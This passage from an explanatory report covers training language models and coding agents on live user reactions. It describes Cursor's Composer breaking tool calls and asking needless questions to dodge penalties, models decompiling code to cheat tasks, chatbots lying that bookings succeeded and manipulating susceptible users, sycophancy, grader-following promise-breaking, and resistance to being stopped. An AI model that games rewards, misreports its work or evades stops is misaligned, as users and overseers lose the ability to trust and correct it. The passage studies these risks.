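
The one failure was the twelfth version, V12, which lowered depth by 2.9% and hardly changed breadth. The previous version had raised depth by 18.2%. V12 had looked strong in offline tests on prompts from real users, where the reward model preferred its answers to its predecessor's 70.7% of the time. Successful versions had usually scored between 50% and 65%. On prompts from internal testers, the reward model preferred V12 only 43.7% of the time. Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed V12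 towards unusual answers that the reward model couldn't judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the win rates on the two sets of prompts, as a warning.

They do not say they trained V12 directly on user signals, but they cite its failure, and four biases they found in the signal models, as reasons not to use those models as rewards in reinforcement learning.

Users rarely give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question because they wait for the final answer, so the signal models favoured long answers over questions. A coding agent trained this way might start editing payment code without first asking which files are off limits.

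Thumbs-up reactions, like hearts, cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and compliments are common. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT‑4o.

**Uneven label ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differs between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model that predicts these reactions can therefore score well by recognising the kind of conversation, regardless of the answer's quality. Suppose 95% of reactions are positive in role-play and 60% in image generation, and both categories have the same number of reactions. A model that knew only the category would score a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one about 75% of the time, counting ties as half. Han and colleagues' heart predictor scored 85% on the same kind of test, but they found it poor at telling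 true answers from false ones.

The signal models' predictions depended too much on how satisfied the user already seemed before the latest answer. Regenerations and stops probably have the same problem, since a user who has already received three bad answers may be quicker to stop or regenerate the fourth.

The team uses two of the signals, continuation and thumbs-up, as extra scores in rejection sampling rather than as rewards. For each prompt, a model writes several candidate answers, the scores rank them, and the best one goes into the training data for the next version if it is good enough. All the candidates answer the same prompt, so any score bonus due to the kind of conversation or the user's mood largely cancels out. Selection is also limited to answers the model has already written.

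Unlike Chai's selection, however, ranking changes the next model. Small preferences can build up over many versions, as they do when a developer repeatedly filters out stopped sessions. If each version reproduced its training data exactly, a habit found in 0.1% of answers could reach 0.4% after one round of choosing the best of four, and about 6% after three rounds.

Training on conversation logs can also teach a model habits that no reward encourages. Nie and colleagues removed every emoji from the answers before scoring them, so that emojis could not raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, which they attribute to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Training on prompts from the latest model's conversations still gave 10.6% more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions' conversations.

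Meta's safeguards protect against a reward model that wrongly predicts engagement, as happened with V12. In the experiment with hearts, the model correctly predicted that users would give more hearts, but the assistant became less helpful. Comparing predicted reactions with real ones would not have caught that. Han and colleagues noticed it only because they measured helpfulness separately.

*CharacterFlywheel* describes many such separate checks, including for tone, refusals, formatting and whether a character follows its instructions, but none for whether users were better off. If a character held something back just as the user was leaving, the predicted chance of a reply within ten minutes would rise. If the user then stayed to find out what it was, the engagement that Meta measures in its A/B tests would rise too.

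## Cursor's models trained on live user reactions

A code editor can record whether the user kept the model's work, which a companion app can't. Cursor has used these records to train two models while programmers were using them: Tab, which suggests the next edit as someone types, and Composer, an agent that carries out whole requests. Cursor has also reported that Composer twice learned to avoid a bad score without avoiding the failure the score was meant to penalize. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the product Grok Build in early December, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*.

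### When to suggest nothing

Tab runs whenever a programmer types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to more than 400 million requests a day. If it shows a suggestion, the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key or ignore it and carry on typing. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explained how Cursor turned these reactions into a reward. In their simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, then

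expected reward for showing a suggestion = 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing the suggestion therefore has a higher expected reward than showing nothing only when p is above 25%. The average reward is 0.15 when p is 40% and −0.15 when p is 10%. One accepted suggestion offsets the penalty for three rejected ones. A developer who wanted a different threshold t could set the reward to 1 − t for an accepted suggestion and −t for a rejected one. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of a suggestion and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more.

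GitHub Copilot had earlier used a separate filter that combined 11 inputs, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and hid suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead used the policy gradient to change Tab itself. This requires on-policy data, so Cursor kept releasing new versions and collecting reactions to them, with each step taking 1.5 to 2 hours.

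The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its accept rate was 28% higher. If the second figure is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since 0.79 × 1.28 is 1.01. For example, if they had previously accepted 25 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 25 of 79, and rejections would fall from 75 to 54. Tab seems to have dropped mostly suggestions that users would have rejected.

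Tab should learn to show nothing when the programmer's next step can't be predicted from the code. A missing suggestion does little harm there, since the programmer hasn't asked for one. The zero reward for showing nothing is less appropriate when a better model could have worked out the answer. Suppose users accept a certain kind of suggestion 20% of the time, but would accept it 50% of the time if Tab made better use of a related file. Showing it now loses 0.05 on average, so training can raise the average reward immediately by suppressing it. Once Tab rarely shows that kind of suggestion, it has few chances to discover the better version, which would earn 0.25 on average.

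A high accept rate can also come from easier suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* warns that optimising for this rate can favour many short, simple suggestions, and GitHub now also measures how many accepted characters stay in the code. But rewarding length can encourage padding. An early version of GitHub's model, trained by reinforcement learning, wrote longer completions padded with comments until GitHub penalised unnecessary ones. GitHub uses accept rates and retained characters to compare models in A/B tests, but does not say that they are part of the training reward.

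A user's lack of response is ambiguous too. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an open-source reproduction of Cursor's method in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds. A programmer who stops to think therefore produces the same label as one who dislikes the code. Training raised a small model's average score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but the developers had too few real users and used an AI judge instead, so the result is weak evidence about learning from people's reactions.

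### A new Composer every five hours

Programmers do ask Composer for something, so doing nothing is usually a failure. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, described how Cursor trains it on live use:

1. Cursor puts the current version of the model into the product and collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with it.
2. Software converts the users' responses into rewards.
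3. Cursor calculates how to change the model's weights and updates them.
4. The new version goes through a set of tests, including Cursor's own benchmark, CursorBench, to check that it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, Cursor releases it and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data fully or almost fully on-policy. The signal is still noisy, and each update needs a large batch of interactions.

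Cursor trains on real users because they are the hardest part of a coding session to simulate. A copy of the user's computer can be very accurate, but a simulated user introduces errors, like those of the simulators that wait their turn. Live training, however, makes failures harder to interpret. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for Composer, points out that a simulation can give a model 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task, while a real user's request produces only one. If 15 of 16 attempts fail, the task was probably hard, but a single failure could mean either a hard task or poor work. A model can therefore lose reward for taking on hard tasks and gain it by avoiding them.

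The model also has to be good before live training starts, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give any feedback. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, says in the same interview that Cursor first teaches the model to reason and use tools in simulated tasks.

For Composer 1.5, Cursor reported three results from A/B tests. The last column below is an interpretation and not part of Cursor's account.

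| Measure | Change | How it could improve without better work |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the code | +2.28% | The agent avoids edits that users might undo |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% | Users miss the fault, or give up without replying |
| Latency (how long users wait) | −10.3% | The agent skips checks |

All three changes are in the right direction, and at least some of the improvement is probably real. But the first two are small, and Cursor gave no sample sizes or margins of error. The measures also aren't fully independent, because users often interrupt an agent for being slow. A faster model may annoy people less even if its code is no better.

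Cursor has not disclosed the full reward. Cassano mentions only signals that the user was "happy or sad" with the model's output, and he declined to describe the reward in the interview. Jackson and colleagues say part of the reward comes from the agent's edits. Cursor does not say that stops, cancellations or regenerations count, so Composer is not a confirmed case of stop avoidance. It is evidence that a model in everyday use learned to escape negative labels, which is closely related.

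### Broken tool calls

To read a file or run a command, Composer writes a tool call, a structured request that Cursor's software carries out. An invalid call, such as one that names a tool that doesn't exist, doesn't run. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls. Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, and so never received a negative reward for them.

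For example, suppose a successful task gets a reward of 1, a failed one gets −1 and the baseline is zero. A discarded example counts as 0, so it scores higher than a failed task.

| Chance of success | Expected reward for trying | Broken call, discarded | Broken call, counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.6 | 0 | −1 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 20% | −0.6 | 0 | −1 |

Under the original rule, a broken call was the better choice whenever the chance of success was below 50%. Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples (last column), which makes trying the better choice unless failure is certain.

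Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" this trick and broke its calls deliberately. Training could produce the same behaviour without the model planning it. On hard tasks, penalties make genuine attempts less likely, and some of the probability they lose goes to broken calls. On easy tasks, genuine attempts earn rewards and become more likely, which makes broken calls rarer. Some internal sign of a task's difficulty is enough for the model's broken calls to become concentrated on tasks it would otherwise fail.

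The model could cause invalid calls itself, just as an agent can provoke stops if its developer discards stopped runs. The original rule probably looked harmless because an invalid call can seem like a technical fault unrelated to how well the model codes.

Cursor's fix blocked this way of avoiding hard tasks but did not make Composer better at them. Composer still has an incentive to find another way to avoid them, and the second hack worked on the same principle.

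### Questions that put off risky edits

Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. It learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Cursor wants Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however many questions it asked. Without a change, the editing rate would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate, but has not published the new formula.

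One way to make the incentive reverse is to charge a small cost for each question and then give the question credit for the edit that follows. In this made-up example, a good edit earns 1, a bad one earns −1 and a question costs 0.2:

| Request | Chance of a good edit now | Chance after an answer | Reward for editing now | Reward for asking, if questions always earn 0 | Reward for asking, with the cost and the later edit |
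|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous | 40% | 90% | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clear and easy | 90% | 90% | 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Clear but difficult | 30% | 30% | −0.4 | 0 | −0.6 |

If questions always earn 0, the agent asks about both the ambiguous request and the difficult one, although an answer helps only with the first. If the reward includes a penalty for asking and counts the later edit, the agent asks only about the ambiguous request. But this reward also pushes it to attempt the difficult request, even though it will probably fail. The agent should be able to say it doesn't expect to succeed, and treating every such admission as evasion would teach it to make confident, bad edits.

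The setting where questions always earn 0 is close to Tab's reward for showing nothing. That reward suits Tab because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But if a programmer asks Composer to repair the login page and gets a needless question, the page is still broken and the programmer has to write a reply.

Meta's models of user reactions were biased against asking questions, the opposite of Cursor's, because people rarely give a question a thumbs-up. Each bias was an unintended result of how the system labeled turns in which the agent hadn't yet delivered anything.

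Putting off risky edits can also make Composer look better on one of Cursor's own measures, the share of edits that stay in the code. If Composer makes 60 easy edits, of which users keep 90%, and 40 risky ones, of which they keep half, users keep 74 of the 100. If it replaces half of the risky edits with questions, they keep 64 of 80. The share rises from 74% to 80%, but users get 10 fewer useful edits. Cursor avoided being misled by also tracking how often Composer made edits.

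### Do real users expose reward hacks?

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live training, because every step between the user's action and the reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, and if the reward captures what they want, a higher reward means a better model. They say each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report" that Cursor can use to improve its training system.

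The difficulty is that the reward must fully capture what users want. If it did, the model would have nothing to hack. In practice, a user can expose a hack only if they notice something is wrong and react, and their reaction either affects the reward or reaches someone at Cursor who is looking for problems.

Users can tell when an agent asks a pointless question, and they may notice when it fails to do the task after a broken call. Yet the reward corrected neither of these hacks. Cursor discarded the examples with broken calls, so any complaints about them never reached training. It caught the excess questions by monitoring the editing rate, and has not said how it discovered the broken calls. A weaker version of the argument holds: developers who monitor the right figures have a good chance of finding a hack that makes the product visibly worse.

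It fails when the hack hides the fault. Suppose a payment test is failing, and Composer changes the code to ignore the error instead of fixing it. The test passes, and the user keeps the edit without complaint. If the shop starts losing orders a week later, that is too late to affect the reward, because Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. The user's satisfaction therefore reinforces the hack. The insecure code in the SWE-chat sessions suggests that users often miss faults of this kind.

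Frequent releases can also hide a slow decline. Cursor tests each version for significant regressions before releasing it. If every release reduced the editing rate by 1%, each drop might look like noise, but at four releases a day the rate would fall by about 70% in a month. Comparing each new version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would make the decline much easier to see.

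Developers can also find hacks in simulated training without real users. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a codebase and asked the model to rebuild it. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the deleted function's signature (its name and inputs). In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the machine-readable form of a program, to reconstruct an outside company's programming interface. Cursor found both hacks with AI tools that monitor the agent's actions.

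Alibaba's Qwen Team measured the effect of this kind of monitoring in *The Verification Horizon* (2026), using coding tasks where an agent could pass the tests by cheating, for example by finding the original fix or tampering with the tests. With monitoring and a filter for badly designed tasks, the share of tasks that agents solved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they solved honestly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. Those tasks had tests that made success easy to measure, so the figures may not carry over to live use. But developers can also inspect what an agent did in live sessions, which can expose hacks that no user would notice.

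### Learning from the code people keep

Other companies train on programmers' behaviour without directly rewarding clicks. In an early example, Augment Code, which makes coding assistants, recorded sequences of text changes, trained a reward model on them and used that model to improve code completion (Dong, 2024, *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*). The company says this helped as much as doubling the model's size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data. It used data only from its own developers and from users who had opted in.

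The clearest contrast with Tab is Tencent Cloud's approach in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a completion model on the code a programmer eventually leaves in place. When the model makes a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor, then tracks what appears between them. Once the programmer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the software treats whatever is now in that gap as the correct answer. Another language model trims this to the part that the original suggestion should have contained.

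If Tab suggests the wrong function and the programmer types the right one, the suggestion simply scores −0.25 under the simplified reward. Echo would use the programmer's function as the training target. Showing nothing is then no longer an easy way to avoid a penalty, because the model learns from what it should have written rather than from a score. In live use, the accept rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

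Echo relies on programmers correcting bad code because they are responsible for the result. This is reasonable for a line they are editing, but less so for hundreds of lines from an agent that they may only skim. Training then treats any fault they miss as part of the right answer. Programmers may also change their minds after a suggestion appears, in which case the model is trained to predict a decision they had not yet made.

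Some developers of agents combine users' reactions with other evidence. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, trained a model to score coding sessions using 24 features of the agent's and user's behaviour, along with human feedback where it existed. Developers can use the scores as a reward or to choose between several attempts. On SWE-bench, a test based on real software issues, picking the highest-scoring of eight attempts beat picking one at random by 15.9 percentage points on tasks where the choice could matter. This is good evidence that the scores can identify working code, but choosing among finished attempts is a much weaker test of the scores than training an agent to maximise them.

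The Qwen Team also trains on what users write and do, and reports improvements on five internal coding benchmarks, including 13.3 percentage points on one private test. It considers users the most faithful judges of whether an agent did what they wanted, and relatively hard to fool because they care whether the result is useful. But it also argues that sustained training on any imperfect measure inevitably leads to reward hacking, so developers must keep improving the measure as the model improves. Cursor's two repairs fit this argument better than the hope that users alone will prevent reward hacking.

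### Longer tasks and fewer reactions

Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for hours between messages from the user. Feedback will then be rarer, but they think it will also be clearer, because the user will judge a finished result instead of one edit. However, a single reaction will cover far more of the agent's actions. Cassano adds that Cursor, which has been trying to shorten its update cycle, will eventually have to lengthen it for this reason.

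A single reward for a long task can be a weak signal about any one mistake. If Composer 2.5 calls a tool that doesn't exist, gets an error and then makes hundreds of valid calls, the mistake barely affects its final reward. Cursor therefore inserts a short hint at the point of the error, such as a list of the available tools, and checks how the hint changes the model's probabilities. It then trains the model to move towards those probabilities at that step without the hint. This locates the mistake and shows the model what to do instead, whereas counting the whole example as negative does neither. Cursor describes using the method in Composer 2.5's main training run, not in the live loop.

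It is unclear how much live reactions contribute to the newest models. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5*, from July 2026, says the company and SpaceXAI trained the model on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including developers' interactions with agents. But it describes reinforcement learning in purpose-built environments and does not mention the five-hour loop. For the later Grok 4.7, Cursor reports a longer reinforcement learning run with more weight on problems that take many hours, again without mentioning live reactions.

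## Experiments on training language models against user approval

Composer learned to avoid negative labels in everyday use, but Cursor has not said whether those labels included user stops. A controlled experiment could isolate the effect of penalising stops by training one copy of an agent with the penalty and another without it, giving both the same tasks, and having independent reviewers look for faults. If users stopped the penalised copy less often than the other copy when both made the same kinds of mistake, the penalised copy would have learned to avoid being stopped.

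Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model against user approval. Some tests measure whether models resist shutdown, but they don't show whether training on users' stops caused any resistance.

In the nearest precedent, *Sentiment Adaptive End-to-End Dialog Systems* (2018), researchers trained a dialogue system with a simulated user and subtracted one point of reward for each interruption, which they treated as a sign of annoyance. The user interrupted in 7.5% of turns. The version that combined this penalty with rewards for the user's mood and a penalty for repetition had the highest task success rate of all those compared. The researchers suggest that adapting to the user's mood lets a system skip unnecessary steps. The higher success rate is a sign of real improvement, but they compared only success and conversation length, so the system could also have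 learned to avoid some interruptions it deserved.

*Integrate the Reward, Don't Sample It* (2026) describes the reverse design, in which a speech model earns reward by stopping. The model listens while it talks and repeatedly decides whether to continue. It should fall silent within two seconds of an interruption, but keep talking if the listener only says something like "mm-hm". If p₁, p₂ and so on are its chances of stopping at each decision in those two seconds, given that it hasn't stopped already, then

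chance of stopping in time = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_K)

If the model has a 20% chance of stopping at each of ten decisions, it has an 89% chance of stopping in time. Every training example contains the user's interjection, so the model can't gain by discouraging people from speaking. This design rewards the model for obeying an interruption, whereas a stop penalty penalizes it for being interrupted. Coding agents need this training less, because the stop button ends their run regardless of what they have learned.

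The remaining experiments concern approval, which users give or withhold after reading an answer.

### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what a chatbot learns when some users approve of answers that harm them. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

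1. The chatbot talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model takes the user's point of view and rates each answer from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of conversations become positive examples, standing in for a thumbs-up, and the bottom sixteenth become negative ones.
4. An algorithm called KTO makes the answers in the positive examples more likely and those in the negative examples less likely. It works with single labelled answers, so it doesn't need preference pairs.

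The simulated users wanted encouragement for a destructive habit, advice on whether to try something risky, agreement with their politics, or help with a booking. Within a few rounds, the chatbot began to encourage drug use and theft when users wanted it to, and to leave out the drawbacks of risky choices.

The booking task is the most relevant to agents. The chatbot's booking tool always returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give low ratings when the chatbot admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, question whether the user should make the trip at all, or keep asking for details as if nothing had happened. Asking for more details resembles the way Composer used questions to put off risky edits.

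A stop penalty could create similar pressure on a coding agent. If programmers often press stop when an agent reports a failed test, reporting failures lowers the agent's reward. But a programmer who can open the files is harder to fool than a simulated user who reads one message and rates it, and the booking experiment gave users no way to check.

### A small group of susceptible users

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users in the therapy conversations susceptible. Each user had a short profile, and the profiles of susceptible users suggested that they depended on the chatbot or were easily persuaded. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still identify them when their profiles didn't describe them as gullible.

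How training examples were selected may help explain why so few users had so much influence. Only one conversation in 16 becomes a positive example, so if susceptible users gave the highest ratings, their 2% of conversations could make up as much as 32% of the positive examples. A developer using stops could amplify a small group's influence in the same way by training only on the most extreme cases.

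Behaviour aimed at a small group is also hard to find. If a chatbot gives harmful advice to 2% of users and a reviewer reads 100 conversations at random, there is a 13% chance that the sample includes none of those users.

With coding agents, the users at risk might be those who rarely check the work. An agent could learn to hide faults from them while working carefully for users who watch closely, which would lower its overall stop rate. Williams and colleagues showed that a small model can learn to distinguish between users in this way from a written profile. It is unknown whether a programmer's messages reveal their habits as clearly.

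### Safeguards that missed or moved the problem

The researchers first added ordinary safety training to every round, but the chatbot still learned the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. However, it scored better on standard tests for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and toxicity, so someone relying on those tests would have thought the safeguard had worked. Even without added safety data, the harmful models' scores were often indistinguishable from the original's, and there was no difference at all when only 2% of users were susceptible.

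They also had GPT-4o-mini read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried filtering with a general instruction, a set of written principles and a five-point scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked best in every case. In the booking task, filtering stopped the chatbot from lying that bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

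A developer who penalised obvious attempts to discourage stops could get a similar result. The agent might no longer warn that an interruption would corrupt the project, but it could still learn to put risky edits where the user was unlikely to look. An evaluation would have to count the faults users missed as well as any such warnings.

When Williams and colleagues let the trained model write private notes before answering, it almost always used them to justify the harmful advice as good for the user, so the notes were not a reliable warning either. Training had not included such notes, so the model had not learned these justifications by being rewarded for them.

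The experiments were designed to show that such behaviour can arise, and they don't estimate how often it would in a real product. Outside the experiments, booking tools don't always fail, and in the advice conversations the simulated users enjoyed the harmful choice and then rated the chatbot more highly. The results also held for Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. But most conversations had only one or two turns, and training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce significantly more harm. The study is therefore weaker evidence about agents that work for hours.

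In multi-turn conversations, simulated users could leave early, but leaving carried no penalty of its own, so the experiment did not test whether the chatbot would learn to keep them from leaving. No real users took part, although Williams and colleagues cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues in which training on human judgements taught models to mislead the people judging them.

### The GPT‑4o update

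OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT‑4o used ratings from real users of ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. The update was sycophantic, which OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, attributed to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time. In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI suspected that the added reward for thumbs ratings had combined with other changes, such as those to memory and the use of fresher data, to weaken the main reward. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

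An added reward can tip a model towards flattery even when the main reward still counts for more. In the following made-up example, the main reward prefers an honest answer and users' ratings prefer a flattering one:

| Answer | Main reward | Predicted user rating | Total with 10% weight on ratings | Total with 30% weight on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.63 | 0.69 |

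The flattering answer earns the higher reward once ratings have more than 25% of the weight. Adding a stop penalty to a reward for working code could similarly favor hiding a bug, if hiding it reduced stops by enough.

OpenAI said the ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Neither account reports that the company retrained the model without one of the changes, so how much the ratings contributed remains uncertain. Han and colleagues' experiment with heart reactions is better evidence of cause, because their models differed only in the weight on hearts.

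The accounts are more definite about why OpenAI's checks failed. Its offline tests had good results, and staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests used to approve a launch measured it. Some expert testers were more worried about the model's tone.

Users seemed to like the new model in the A/B test, but the test was a weak check because it measured user approval, which the model had been trained to win. A developer who trained a model on user stops and then used the stop rate to decide whether to launch it would make the same mistake.

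OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April and had recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's system prompt that night and began the full rollback on Monday. Wider use revealed within days a problem that the tests had missed. This gives some support to Cursor's argument that real users expose bad behaviour, although users can't see a concealed bug in an answer the way they can see flattery.

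Afterwards OpenAI committed to letting problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch, even when A/B results were good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, offer some users an optional early trial, and give more weight to expert testers' judgement and users' long-term satisfaction. It did not say it would stop training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Thumbs-up reactions cluster at the end of conversations, Meta found, but users stop an answer before the model has finished it. Flattery might make people less likely to stop an answer, but OpenAI published no figures on stops. The episode therefore shows only that a reward based on approval can accompany a harmful change in a widely used model.

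### Following the user or the grader

A model that behaves well in training may be doing what its users want or what it expects will be rewarded. The two usually look the same because the grader, the process that scores the model's answers, is supposed to reward what users want. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about the grader.

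The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wrote large sets of fictional articles, papers and textbooks. In one set, graders preferred list comprehensions (a compact way to write a loop in the programming language Python), while users preferred ordinary for-loops. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same coding tasks, and calculated

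grader gap = share using comprehensions when the grader prefers them − share using comprehensions when the user prefers them

A model that always followed the grader would score 100 percentage points, and one that always followed the user would score −100. Both sets are needed because a single set would mention comprehensions more favourably or more often, and either could make the model write more of them. The experiment leaves the preferences out of the prompt, although including them would have been simpler, because models sometimes recognise such instructions as a test and adjust their answers.

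Højmark and colleagues applied this method to several stages of a training run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader as training went on. Its choices between other authorities, such as users and a fictional EU regulation, changed much less, so the model had not simply become more responsive to every preference it read about.

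They also set honesty against finishing a task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could complete the task only by using it. The documents said either that graders rewarded completion while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise:

| Stage of training | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
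|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that graders reward completion, so those documents didn't make it less honest. The large change came from learning that graders reward honesty. At the early stage, both sets of documents made the model more honest, perhaps because they discussed honesty at length. The growing difference between the two sets' effects is still evidence that the late model's honesty depended more on what it thought graders would reward.

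To check that the method measured what they intended, the researchers tried it on models that others had deliberately trained to cheat on tests. For one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. The gap changed far less for a second model, based on Kimi K2.5, whose cheating was weaker.

The trend may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The o3 versions also had no safety training, so they may not behave like the model OpenAI released.

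If a developer used stops as reward, the user's click would affect the model's score. A reward-seeking agent that believed stops would lower its score might hide a fault from the user. The same agent might make itself easier to interrupt if it believed its developer rewarded this. Højmark and colleagues' results therefore suggest that some models' willingness to be stopped could depend on what they have learned about the consequences, but they don't show that models resist people who try to stop them.

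The same method could test whether an agent reports fewer of its errors to avoid being stopped. One copy of the agent would read documents saying that developers penalise the model when users stop it, and another would read documents saying that developers ignore stops. If the first copy reported fewer of its own errors while users could still intervene, it would probably be doing so to avoid being stopped.

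### Why varied training may favour general strategies

Højmark and colleagues expect more reinforcement learning to produce more reward-seeking, because following the grader earns reward in many kinds of task. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that more varied training with the same computing power favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

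Suppose a developer runs 1,000 training updates. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets about 100 chances to be reinforced if there are 10 kinds of task, and about 10 chances if there are 100. A strategy that works on all of them gets 1,000 chances in both cases, so its advantage grows from tenfold to a hundredfold.

*Physics of RL* explores the same hypothesis with a simplified mathematical model. Even when reward-seeking starts out rarer, enough additional variety can make it dominate. The boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is almost a straight line when starting probability and variety are plotted on logarithmic scales, so each tenfold drop in starting probability requires variety to grow by a roughly constant factor.

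Logs from deployed agents vary widely because they come from many people and projects. Training on stops would therefore favour habits that lower the stop rate across almost all of them. Such habits might include writing reassuring progress reports or running the tests before declaring success. Variety alone doesn't determine which habit training would reinforce more, and no one has yet tested the prediction about reward-seeking with stops.

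A habit can also spread without affecting users at all. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation, which biologists use to study natural selection:

change in a trait's average = selection + transmission

In a language model, selection is the part of the change that occurs because answers with more of the trait become more or less likely. Transmission is the part that occurs because the same answers come to show the trait more or less strongly. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on school mathematics problems for 20 updates and tracked patterns in its internal activity. They trained only the layers after the one they measured, which ruled out transmission, and the equation still accurately accounted for how the patterns changed.

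The same could happen with stops. Suppose users rarely interrupt short runs, and short runs usually begin with a cheerful summary. Training the model to avoid stops would then make cheerful summaries more common, even if they had never kept anyone from pressing stop. To find out whether the summaries prevent stops, a developer would have to remove them from a random selection of runs and see whether users stopped those runs more often.

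## Treating a stop as evidence about what the person wants

If a developer subtracts a point for every stop, the agent can get a higher reward by preventing stops. The developer can instead treat a stop as evidence that what the agent was doing was probably bad. Preventing the stop then improves nothing, because the action is just as bad when nobody stops it, and the agent loses evidence about whether the action was bad.

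Suppose the coding agent is overwriting a colleague's payment code. If it aims to do what the programmer wants, it gains nothing by hiding the edit, because the colleague's work is still lost and the agent will probably repeat the mistake.

People seem to intend their feedback as information. In two experiments with a virtual animal-training task, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* found that people used rewards and punishments more like comments on particular actions than like a quantity for the learner to maximise. Ho, Cushman and colleagues examine the same contrast in *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements*. A user who presses stop may not be trying to teach anything, but the click can still be evidence about what they want.

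### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an agent has reason to let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action that is worth U to the person. The person knows U, but the robot does not. The robot's aim is to do as well as possible for the person, and it has three choices:

- It can act without asking, for instance by disabling its off switch first. The result is worth U.
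- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The person then either allows it, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

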